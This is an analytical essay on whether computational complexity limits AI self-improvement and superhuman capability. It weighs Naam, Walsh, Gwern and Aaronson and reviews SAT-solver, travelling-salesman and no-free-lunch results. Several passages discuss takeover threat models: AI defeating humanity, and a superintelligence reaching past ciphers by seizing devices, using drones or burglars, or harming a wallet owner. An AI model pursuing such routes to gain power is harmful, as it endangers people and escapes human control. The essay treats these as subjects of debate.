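The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 essay he later updated, that the difficulty lies in designing minds. He argues against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI builds a smarter successor in less time than its own creation took, until each step takes less than a second. He states his assumption explicitly in a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam thinks creating a mind of "intelligence 2" would probably take more than twice the effort of creating one of intelligence 1, and that the difficulty might grow with the square or cube of intelligence, or even exponentially. He reports a reader's calculations in which self-improvement then tails off in almost every case.

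His evidence comes from chemistry and industry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet exact simulation remains intractable for systems of more than a few electrons. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next generation. This feedback loop helped drive decades of progress, but the time needed for each doubling stayed roughly constant.

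Naam concludes that there will be no hard takeoff. He fully believes that digital minds with human-level or greater reasoning are possible, though harder to build than many people expect. He also points out that the first AI smarter than a person would still be far less capable than the community of people and computers that produced it.

No one has proved how the difficulty of designing a mind grows with its intelligence. A complexity theorem needs a defined problem and a measure of the size of its instances, but "intelligence 2" has no agreed unit, and Adams objects to the word "intelligence" for this reason. Naam presents the link with chemistry as an analogy. His argument is best read as a forecast of diminishing returns to research, which has to be tested against evidence about research.

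Walsh makes a similar forecast. If each generation of AI gains only half as much as the previous one, an AI can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who argued in 2011 that a deeper understanding of natural systems requires more and more specialised knowledge. They use "complexity" in its everyday sense, to mean the intricacy of the subject.

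Walsh warned against confusing skill at a task with the ability to improve that skill. In 2016 he observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had contributed nothing to the design of deep learning algorithms. That observation is out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in training neural networks, and have improved the circuits of production chips. They expect frictions to slow any runaway growth eventually, but say nobody knows at what point.

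Walsh and Naam also mean different things by runaway growth. Walsh rejects exponential growth in intelligence, while Naam rejects growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Naam's example of an ordinary feedback loop is Intel, whose steady doublings are exponential. Even steady exponential growth could take AI far beyond human ability within decades, so the Intel example is a stronger argument against a sudden jump than for a limit on how capable AI eventually becomes.

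*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to doubt recursive self-improvement. It accepts that AI can make its own software more efficient, but compares the benefit to that of faster processors. It argues that an AI would still lack reliable information, because noisy data about chaotic processes give limited insight and collecting better data requires acting in the world. This argument would hold even if every computational problem were easy.

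### Barriers to present methods

The claim that AI will not reach even human level needs a different kind of argument. Humans exist, so human-level performance cannot depend on solving intractable problems quickly. A critic can still argue that a particular way of building or running a machine will never reach that level.

One version of the argument concerns building AI. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues put forward the Ingenia theorem, according to which learning a human-like system from data is intractable. They conclude that machine learning cannot in practice produce human-level AI. The other version concerns running a finished system. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the word or fragment of a word that it produces, and some critics infer that it cannot perform sufficiently complex tasks. Neither version would rule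 out every possible design for human-level AI.

Concerns about how much computation learning requires are older than language models. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published in 1992 about a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit produces a 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any choice of weights lets the network classify a given set of labelled examples correctly is NP-complete. A network may therefore be able to represent a solution that no fast training method is guaranteed to find. The paper adds that this is a worst-case result, which does not imply that every training problem in practice is hard.

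## The reply that complexity is no bar

People who think AI could far surpass human ability usually accept the hardness theorems but dispute the steps that lead from them to the conclusion that AI will be weak. The fullest version of their case is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. He thought those who argue that complexity limits AI had left much of their argument unstated, so he filled in the gaps.

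### The complexity argument as a chain

In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, most tasks an intelligent agent must perform belong to hard complexity classes, and no agent can solve large instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and the slightly greater rewards it gains make little difference in the long run. If this holds for each AI, it holds for all of them together, and the arrival of AI will change very little.

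| Link in the chain | Gwern's objection | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important tasks are hard | The proofs cover exact, general, worst-case solutions | Whether real problems are as hard as the worst case; No free lunch theorems and the structure of natural problems |
| Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes | Programs already solve some very large instances | Mathematical proof as a test of the old and new arguments; What P versus NP would and would not decide |
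| The best agent solves only slightly larger instances | Better code and more hardware can open a wide gap | How much an advantage is worth when problems are hard |
| Slightly larger instances bring slightly greater rewards | A narrow edge can win a whole contest | The same section |
| Slightly greater rewards matter little in the long run | Small advantages compound | The same section |
| Many AIs together also matter little | Software is easy to copy in huge numbers | The same section |

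The conclusion follows only if all six links in the argument hold. For example, even if all important tasks were intractable, an AI could have enormous influence if solving slightly larger instances were enough to beat every competitor. If each link independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. But showing that one link is false does not prove the opposite conclusion, since AI could disappoint for reasons unrelated to complexity.

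The chain of reasoning does not cover Lighthill's claim that people must supply a program's knowledge, or the arguments that present methods cannot produce or run a human-level system. If those arguments are right, AI would stop before it matched people, let alone surpassed them.

The chain's conclusion is also stronger than the one most critics draw. Adams, for example, argues only against godlike powers. Gwern also accepts that complexity classes show "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", but he and Adams disagree about how much power is possible short of omnipotence.

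### Ways around a hardness proof

Gwern's main objection to the first link is that a proof about a general problem often doesn't apply to the task at hand. Sorting is a simple example, although it is not an intractable problem. A million items can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders, and each comparison between two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so any method that relies on comparisons alone needs about 18.5 million of them in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through the list once, count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order. This method doesn't compare items, so the 18.5 million minimum doesn't apply.

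One of his less promising suggestions is to use randomised algorithms. These may occasionally give a wrong answer, but repeating the calculation can make an error less likely than a hardware fault. Most theorists doubt that this helps with intractable problems. Aaronson (2017) explains in *P ?= NP* that they conjecture randomness never makes a problem outside P solvable in polynomial time.

Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, which depend on the machine and the code rather than the size of the instance. He thinks that specialised chips, careful programming and more computers could let one agent solve instances twice or ten times as large as another's. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the running time grows. If the best algorithm takes n^2 steps, a machine a million times faster can handle instances 1,000 times larger. If it takes 2^n steps, the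 same speed adds only about 20 units to the size. The objection therefore works well for tasks whose running time grows slowly, but not for the exponential ones the critics have in mind.

### Replies about self-improvement

To illustrate his argument about designing minds, Naam calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could always do better by copying itself.

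The figure is also inconsistent with Naam's starting point, in which a team of intelligence 1 has built a mind of intelligence 2, a task of difficulty 2^2, or 4. An AI that works twice as well as the team can complete a task of difficulty 8 in the same time, so it can build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41 percent more intelligent than itself. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4 without reaching it.

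Naam was therefore right that, on his assumptions, the gains level off, but they do so at four times the intelligence of the entire team. They level off only because every generation has the same time and computing power, an assumption that Gwern rejects. If each generation had twice the computing power of the one before, intelligence in this model would double every time. The model can't predict what real AI systems will do, because nobody knows how the difficulty grows, but it shows how much the result depends on the supply of hardware.

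Walsh had made the related point that an AI's intelligence would never double if its gains halved with each generation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. He was right that diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a ceiling, but this series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so such growth would hardly be an explosion. Yampolskiy had published most of Walsh's arguments a year before Walsh did, though he leaned towards expecting a singularity. He thought Walsh's strongest objection was probably that people confuse skill at a task with the ability to improve that skill.

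### Limits that apply to people too

Even if every important task were hard, machines might still surpass people. Aaronson argues that if P differs from NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computers and plausibly to human brains as well, so it implies nothing about the gap between the two. He writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better heuristics than the ones people inherited from a billion years of evolution, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Both sets of heuristics could be imperfect.

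The comparison would fail if people had a special ability to solve hard problems. In his essay for philosophers, Aaronson sees no reason to believe they do. Factoring is in NP, so a person who could solve NP-complete problems quickly could also factor enormous numbers, but people are worse at factoring than computers.

Aaronson considers a narrower possibility, that people are better at noticing patterns that make a particular instance easy. Suppose a program has to determine whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes, one to a hole. A person sees at once that they can't. Written as a logical formula, the puzzle has about a million variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Theorists have proved that large classes of satisfiability algorithms take exponential time on formulas like this, because they try arrangement after arrangement without comparing the number of pigeons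 with the number of holes. A program that counts both solves the puzzle immediately. The example shows a weakness in some algorithms, and Aaronson says that anyone who thinks no efficient program could match people at spotting such patterns has to explain why.

Yampolskiy makes a similar point in response to Walsh's remark that no increase in speed makes undecidable problems solvable. He says that an AI can count as superintelligent without solving them, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He is less convincing when he adds that quantum computers, or some undiscovered kind of machine, would avoid most of the limits from complexity. Nobody knows a way for a quantum computer to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and Aaronson has proposed as a working principle that no physical device can.

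An online commenter with the username lazygraduatestudent, who reports studying complexity theory, illustrated the comparison between AI and people with the board game Go. Working out exactly who wins from a randomly chosen position, and by how much, might be beyond a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. An AI doesn't need to do this to beat people at Go, because people can't do it either.

Gwern objected that this example leaves open the possibility that people and machines are equally powerful because neither can solve the harder problems. He is right that a shared limit doesn't determine how far apart they are below it. But they are not equal at Go, since programs now beat the best professionals even though nobody can solve the full game.

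The commenter also suggested that people might be able to understand anything an AI does, if only slowly. With enough time, pencils and paper, a person can carry out the steps of any computer program, but that is a poor guide to what the person will ever do. If the person were a million times slower than the AI, following one second of its work would take nearly 12 days, and following one day would take about 2,700 years. Gwern answered that a chimpanzee might also learn to follow the rules of a simple computing machine, but this would not give it the abilities of a Go program.

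### Changing the problem

An agent can sometimes avoid having to solve a hard problem. Gwern describes a warehouse robot that can't find its way around as well as a human worker. Its owners can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor instead of waiting for better machine vision. A driverless car with worse eyesight than a human driver can carry lidar, which measures distances with a laser. He also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said of the weather that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

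Codebreaking is a more serious example. The US National Security Agency obtained secret messages without any mathematical breakthrough, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. It intercepted computers in the post to plant devices in them, stole encryption keys and tapped the cables between data centres. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security.

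Lazygraduatestudent replied with a system that would be much harder to get around. Two people could build devices that only edit text and encrypt it with RSA, a cipher based on the difficulty of factoring, and connect them by a wire. An eavesdropper would have to break the cipher or get hold of one of the devices. Gwern reasonably doubted that people would build the devices without mistakes and keep them safe. (A large quantum computer could also break RSA, though cryptographers have designed other ciphers to withstand one.) Still, the example shows that getting around a problem has its own difficulties. An AI that needs physical access to a device must have a drone, a burglar or some other means of reaching it, and the owners can defend against that.

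A substitute also has to provide what the agent originally wanted. Floor markings are useful in a warehouse because the goal is to move goods, and how the robot finds its way doesn't matter. Someone who needs the exact value of a Go position isn't helped by a program that only plays well. Gwern replied that random Go positions don't arise naturally, but then the dispute is about which problems do.

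### How much complexity theory can predict

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and claims that computational complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI or of people. It relies on the usual qualifications to hardness theorems, and adds that an agent may be able to avoid a hard problem altogether.

In the comments, a reader asked whether combinatorial explosion might still limit what intelligence can achieve. A respondent answered that people have designed engines and processors without trying every possible design. The respondent conceded that even a superintelligence would probably be unable to break some ciphers, but asked why this should matter if the machine could take apart both the owner of a bitcoin wallet and the computer that holds it. The respondent also acknowledged that developing such technology might itself require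 solving an intractable problem, and offered human success at design as weak evidence that it would not.

The concession about ciphers refutes the claim as stated. Banks, armies and anyone who sends a private message rely on ciphers, so a limit on breaking them matters in practice. The prediction also rests on complexity theory, because the failure of existing computers to break a cipher does not prove that it is secure. The limit on breaking ciphers does not settle whether an AI could do great harm.

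Aaronson takes a middle position. He accepts that heuristics often find good enough solutions and that real instances often have helpful structure. But he points out that cryptographers deliberately create instances for which this is false, and that nearly all complexity theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case. *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* adds that people who insist on the best possible answer, rather than just a better one than their competitors have, often end up with the hard instances.

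He also suspects that hard problems seem rarer in practice than they are because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. Nobody looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, by trying every formal proof up to a billion lines long, or tries every possible 10-megabyte program to find one that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Both searches are problems in NP, and people could seriously consider them if a practical algorithm showed that P equals NP.

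Computational complexity does not guarantee that people will stay ahead of machines. Aaronson calls it a common misunderstanding that computers can never replace human mathematicians if P differs from NP. He sees no reason why a computer could not simulate a brain. If machines overtake people, he expects them to lack a general method for automating mathematical discovery, as people do now.

The commenter Lazygraduatestudent reached much the same view from everyday problems, listing scheduling flights, proving theorems, finding bugs in programs and predicting how proteins fold as hard both in theory and in practice. Protein folding is now a weaker example, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of many proteins accurately without solving the general problem. The commenter expected computers to schedule flights better than people do but remain extremely far from the optimum.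 Complexity theory alone cannot establish how far, because that depends on the schedules airlines need.

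## Whether real problems are as hard as the worst case

Researchers have to measure the difficulty of real instances, such as those from airlines, chip makers and delivery firms, by running programs on them. They have done this most thoroughly for satisfiability (SAT). SAT is a natural test because, by Cook's theorem, engineers can translate any problem in NP into a logical formula and give it to a general-purpose program called a SAT solver.

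### Conflict-driven clause learning

A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true. It must find true and false values that satisfy every clause, or prove that there are none. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, a method from the 1990s. Suppose a carmaker wants to know which combinations of options it can build under five rules:

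- A towbar requires the large engine.
- Leather seats require seat heating.
- A sunroof requires the slim battery.
- The large engine and a sunroof together require extra cooling.
- Extra cooling and the slim battery do not fit in the same car.

Each rule is a clause. The first, for example, amounts to "no towbar, or the large engine". The solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that the car has a towbar.
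2. It works out the consequences. The car must have the large engine, and nothing else follows. The solver guesses again, this time leather seats, which adds seat heating.
3. It guesses a sunroof. This requires the slim battery and, because of the large engine, extra cooling. Those two don't fit together, so the solver has met a conflict.
4. It traces the conflict back to its causes, which are the sunroof and the large engine, and adds a new clause: no car has both.
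5. It jumps back to the earliest point at which the new clause has a consequence, just after the towbar. It drops the guess about leather seats, which played no part in the conflict, and rules out the sunroof.

A program that only undid its last guess would also rule out the sunroof, but it would not record why. If it had guessed 30 unrelated options between the towbar and the sunroof, it could run into the same conflict in each of their roughly one billion combinations. The new clause prevents all of these repeated conflicts.

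Every learned clause follows logically from the earlier ones. If the solver reaches a conflict when it has no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution, and the list of learned clauses is a proof that a separate program can check.

### Performance on industrial formulas

*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that solvers of this kind routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. But the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2026) compares two formulas from a 2023 contest, each used to check whether two circuits always give the same output. One had 260,000 variables, and a solver took 1.33 seconds to find an input on which the circuits differed. The other had only 4,000 variables, but its circuits were equivalent,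 and no solver running on a single processor core could prove this in 5,000 seconds, although some parallel solvers did.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver in that year's annual contest settled 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The contest asks entrants to contribute formulas, at least ten of which an old solver can't finish in a minute but the entrant's own solver can finish in an hour. This leaves out many trivial formulas and many hopeless ones, so the result doesn't show that solvers can handle 82 percent of industrial problems.

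The 2026 results also show that adding hardware can help very little. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news item from a research group in Karlsruhe, the best sequential solver settled 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best solver with 32 cores settled 300 within 1,000 seconds each, and a solver with 800 cores settled 301 within 200 seconds each. The 800-core solver used up to 32 times as much processor time per formula as the sequential one and settled 25 more. Parallel programs waste some of that time, but the small gain is still roughly what one would expect if the remaining formulas were exponentially hard.

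Contest results don't show how running time grows with formula size, because each formula has a fixed size. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this growth directly in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. They took 766 circuits from a hardware-checking contest and used a solver to check whether each could first go wrong at step 1, at step 2 and so on up to step 100. Each formula contains one copy of the circuit per step, so the formulas get steadily longer. The researchers fitted a curve to the solver's running time on each circuit.

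| Growth of running time | Circuits, with clause learning | Circuits, without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial but faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

With clause learning, running time grew no faster than polynomially on 78 percent of the circuits. This is strong evidence against using NP-completeness to predict practical difficulty. But Adams claimed that naturally occurring hard problems are common enough to confine an AI, and about a fifth of these circuits are evidence for his claim. Each circuit's growth was classified only by a statistical fit over at most 100 steps, and exponential growth with a small enough exponent may never matter in practice.

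### A search through 10^2355 colourings

SAT solvers have also settled a question in pure mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a^2 + b^2 = c^2. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for determining whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A SAT solver proved this without checking each of the more than 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825.

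In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek first divided the problem into cases, using heuristics that look ahead to see which choices simplify the formula most. They then solved the cases by clause learning. The computation took about two days on 800 cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. A separate team later regenerated the proof in a million cases and checked it with a formally verified program, which took 2,608 days of computing time (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, 2016).

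Heuristics and learned clauses removed nearly all of an astronomically large search. The remaining search was still enormous by human standards, and nobody could have known beforehand that 800 cores would be enough to complete it.

### Travelling salesman records

A desktop computer solved a travelling salesman problem in 0.88 seconds by finding the shortest walking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. Yet newspapers often report that computers can't solve even small problems of this kind. One *Washington Post* article put the time for 22 cities at 1,000 years on a laptop, which is roughly right for a program that checks every tour.

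The usual method of finding the shortest tour starts with an easier problem, in which the program gives each road a number from 0 to 1 instead of deciding whether to use it. The numbers on the roads at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour arrives by one road and leaves by another. The program uses linear programming to minimize the total length, with each road's length multiplied by its number. Every tour satisfies the rule, so no tour can be shorter than this minimum. The program then raises this lower bound by adding rules that every tour satisfies but the current answer breaks. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a road and considers the tours with and without it separately. Once the lower bound meets the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

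In 2006 a team used this method to solve an instance with 85,900 points from a computer chip, a record that Gwern cites. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest road-map instance solved, which dates from 2025. The number of possible tours of those bars is a 2 followed by about 367,308 zeros. The university's *3D Star TSPs* lists still larger exact solutions for tours of stars, using straight-line distances through space.

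| Instance | Number of stops | Best tour known |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a chip | 16,928 | At most 0.023 percent too long; unsolved since 2002 |
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | Shortest possible |
| Points on a chip | 85,900 | Shortest possible |
| Stars | 119,614 | Shortest possible |
| Cities of the world | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0474 percent too long |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | At most 0.00074 percent too long |
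| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | At most 0.38 percent too long |

As with SAT, size alone does not determine an instance's difficulty. The smallest instance in the table remains open, although researchers have solved three much larger ones exactly. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* gives its best tour as 52,850 units long, while the best lower bound is 52,838.

Better methods account for much of the progress. In 2016 the Waterloo group needed about 231 years of processor time and 830,505 subproblems to solve an instance with 49,603 American historic sites. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that the Korean bars took 44 years of processor time and 2,121 subproblems, after the group put more effort into raising the lower bound before splitting the problem. The group acknowledges that it may just have been lucky with this instance.

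### Presburger arithmetic in program checking

Rabin was pessimistic about theorem provers largely because of the Fischer-Rabin theorem about Presburger arithmetic. Program checkers now settle statements in fragments of that theory every day.

Suppose a program reads item i + 1 of a list of n items at a point where 0 ≤ i and i < n − 1. To show that it never reads past the end, a checker asks whether any whole numbers satisfy those two conditions and also i + 1 ≥ n. None do, so the program is safe. Checkers send questions like this to SMT solvers such as Microsoft's Z3. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

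An SMT solver combines clause learning with arithmetic. Its SAT solver assigns true or false to each inequality, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether any numbers fit that assignment. If none do, the procedure returns a clause that forbids the conflicting combination of inequalities, and the SAT solver continues. The yearly SMT-COMP contest includes problems in many theories, such as linear arithmetic over the integers.

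These results are consistent with the theorem, because Fischer and Rabin's hard sentences describe immense computations by nesting phrases like "for every number" and "there is a number", and the questions that come from programs usually have few such phrases or none. Without them, the problem is only NP-complete, far easier than the full theory. Still, Rabin's prediction that most short sentences would be too hard for a prover has failed for the kind of sentence program checkers use.

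### Why instances can be easier than the worst case

Hardness may depend on some quantity that is small in practice. For example, suppose the museum that wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor has n = 1,000 junctions and wants to know whether k = 20 guards are enough. Trying every set of junctions would mean trying 2^1000 sets. A better method picks any unguarded corridor and tries placing a guard at each end in turn, since at least one end must have a guard. In each case, it then does the same with another unguarded corridor. It stops after placing 20 guards, so it explores at most 2^20 branches. With about n steps per branch, the total is about 2^k × n, or 10^9 steps, which takes about a second at a billion steps per second.

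The work is still exponential, but in the number of guards, not the size of the museum. Parameterized complexity is the study of problems whose hardness can be confined in this way. If the museum needed 100 guards, the same method could take 10^33 steps. The approach also seems not to work at all for some problems. To find 20 people among 1,000 who all know each other, a program could check all 3 × 10^41 groups of 20. Somewhat faster methods exist, but nobody knows one in which the exponential part of the running time depends only on the size of the group, and most theorists think none exists.

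Accepting an approximate answer can remove most of the work. An hour after receiving the data on Korean bars, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had found a tour 0.09 percent longer than the shortest. He found the shortest tour the next day, but the proof that it was the shortest took until March. The first tour would have been good enough for a delivery firm. For the knapsack problem, a polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within 1 percent of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage.

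Bad instances may also be rare. The simplex method has been used for linear programming since the 1940s and is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed instances that force a standard version of it to take exponentially many steps. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that if slight random noise is added to the numbers in any instance, the expected number of steps for a version of the method becomes polynomial. Measured data usually contain some noise, so the theorem explains much of why the method is fast in practice, though few successful heuristics have such a good explanation.

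### Instances that stay hard

Not all hard cases are rare or contrived. Each clause in a random 3-SAT formula contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. Nearly every such formula has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none do when there are many. The change comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable and gets sharper as formulas get longer. Solvers' running times peak near this threshold, as Singh and colleagues recount.

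At lower ratios of clauses to variables there are many solutions, and at higher ratios contradictions appear sooner. But formulas at higher ratios are only relatively easy. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, nearly all long formulas need exponentially long proofs by resolution. Resolution is the rule that combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". Clause-learning solvers derive all their new clauses with it, so the typical random formula above the threshold is hard for them. Industrial formulas are quite different from random ones, and Singh and colleagues report that the ratio is a poor guide to their difficulty.

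The pigeonhole formulas that Aaronson discussed are hard for the same reason. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of them is exponentially long, so better guessing cannot help a solver restricted to resolution. A standard solver can get stuck on formulas with little more than a dozen pigeons.

Yet the formulas become easy for a program that recognises the pigeons as interchangeable and considers only one of the many equivalent arrangements. The winning sequential entry in 2026 combined a solver with a tool for exploiting these symmetries. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, from the organisers of a related contest, notes that an instance is easy only for a particular algorithm. Unlike an NP-hardness theorem, which concerns every algorithm, Haken's theorem limits one style of reasoning.

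Approximation has limits of that stronger kind. In Max-3SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause has three different variables. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens one time in eight if a program sets every variable by tossing a coin. Random guessing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and a simple refinement always reaches at least that share.

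In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing to satisfy any fixed share above 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies them all. If P differs from NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a meaningfully better result than setting each variable by coin toss, so for some problems an AI cannot rely on efficiently finding even a nearly perfect answer. Håstad's theorem concerns guarantees for all instances, though, and solvers satisfy every clause of many industrial formulas.

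### How much of the success theory explains

Researchers have looked for a measurable property that separates easy industrial formulas from hard ones. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in industrial formulas form clusters with relatively few links between them, while those in random formulas don't. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with strong clusters. Zhang and colleagues then found that the clusters were equally strong in the circuits with linear growth and in those with exponential growth.

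Treewidth, a measure of how tangled the links between variables are, also failed to explain the solver's running time. It stays small in all these circuit formulas as they lengthen, so a method designed to exploit it would scale linearly on every one, but the actual solver did not scale linearly on all of them. Another proposed explanation was that real formulas have a small "backdoor", a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave an easy formula. But industrial formulas often have only large backdoors, and backdoor size only weakly predicts running time.

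Singh and colleagues propose a newer explanation, the "proofdoor". They divide a formula into chunks, such as the successive steps of a circuit, and after each chunk they write a summary of what the solver must carry forward. If the summaries stay small, the solver never has to return to earlier chunks. They prove that the formula then has a resolution proof of about n × 3^(w+s) × k × c steps. Here k is the number of chunks, c is the largest number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the number of earlier summary clauses that each new one depends on. The exponential part depends only on w and s, much as it depended only on the number of guards in the museum example.

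The evidence so far favours this idea but is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the solver had in effect derived one set of summaries in order. Where the check finished, the solver had done so for 102 of 133 linear circuits and 7 of 18 exponential ones. The check ran out of time on another 109 linear and 53 exponential circuits. The theorem also assumes an idealised solver that makes the right guesses.

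Shuffling a formula's clauses does not affect whether a solution exists, but when Zhang and colleagues did this to formulas from the linear group, the solver took 738 percent longer on average. How easy a formula is to solve therefore depends partly on the order in which engineers wrote its clauses. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its members have proofs of polynomial length. Researchers have to run solvers on a class of real problems to find out whether it is easy, and the result applies only to that class and those solvers.

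## No free lunch theorems and the structure of natural problems

A solver that works well on circuits can fail on random formulas. The no free lunch theorems, two results from the 1990s, show more generally that no method of search or learning outperforms any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. But most possible problems are nothing like the ones that people and machines meet, so the theorems, though correct, do not prove some critics' claim that no machine can be intelligent in general.

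### The search theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that look for a good point in a finite set by testing one point at a time. Such a method knows only the values it has found so far, and it never tests a point twice. A problem is any function f that gives every point a value. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, any two methods a and b satisfy

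Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that method a finds in its first m tests, and c is any rule for turning that list into a score. The symbol δ equals 1 if the score is k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which a method scores k, and the two counts are equal for every k.

Suppose three possible sites for a well lie in a row down a hillside, with the lowest on the right. Each site has water (1) or doesn't (0), so there are eight possible functions from sites to values. One driller works from the left and another from the right, and each stops when they find water.

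| Values from left to right | Attempts from the left | Attempts from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No water | No water |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both drillers find water on the first attempt for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. A driller who starts in the middle and uses the result to choose the next site does no better, because whatever the results so far, exactly half of the functions that fit them have water at any given untested site.

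If water at one site always means water at every lower site, only the four non-decreasing functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A driller who starts from the right then finds water at the first attempt whenever there is any, while starting from the left takes two attempts on average. Starting from the left is better on the other four functions, averaging 1.25 attempts against 2 from the right, but those functions never occur here, so starting from the right has no disadvantage.

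Averaged over all possible functions, no method would search a large space efficiently. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests needed to find one of n solutions among N points as (N + 1)/(n + 1), so finding a single solution among a million points takes about 500,000 tests. Wolpert and Macready note that, on this average, moving uphill is no better than moving downhill for finding a maximum.

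The theorem does not cover some important methods. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which evaluates partial solutions to discard many complete ones at once. The programs behind the travelling salesman records use this method. SAT solvers also fall outside the theorem because they read the clauses of a formula instead of just testing assignments. The theorem concerns the number of tests rather than computing time, so it is a separate limit from computational complexity.

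### The learning theorem

David Wolpert had published a similar theorem in 1996 about learners that study some labelled examples and then predict the labels of others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that with two possible labels, every learner averages exactly 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples over all possible ways of labelling them.

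In the drilling example, someone who knows the values at the left and middle sites is left with two possible functions, one with water on the right and one without. Averaged over all eight functions, any rule for guessing the third value is right half the time. If only non-decreasing functions occur, water in the middle guarantees water on the right, and a learner that assumes this will beat one that doesn't.

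The restriction to unseen examples prevents a learner from getting credit for memorizing its training examples. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this restriction to the rule that a search may not test the same point twice.

Goldblum and colleagues use a sequence of a million 1s to show how extreme the uniform average is. If all sequences are equally likely, the next element is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no learner could learn anything from experience.

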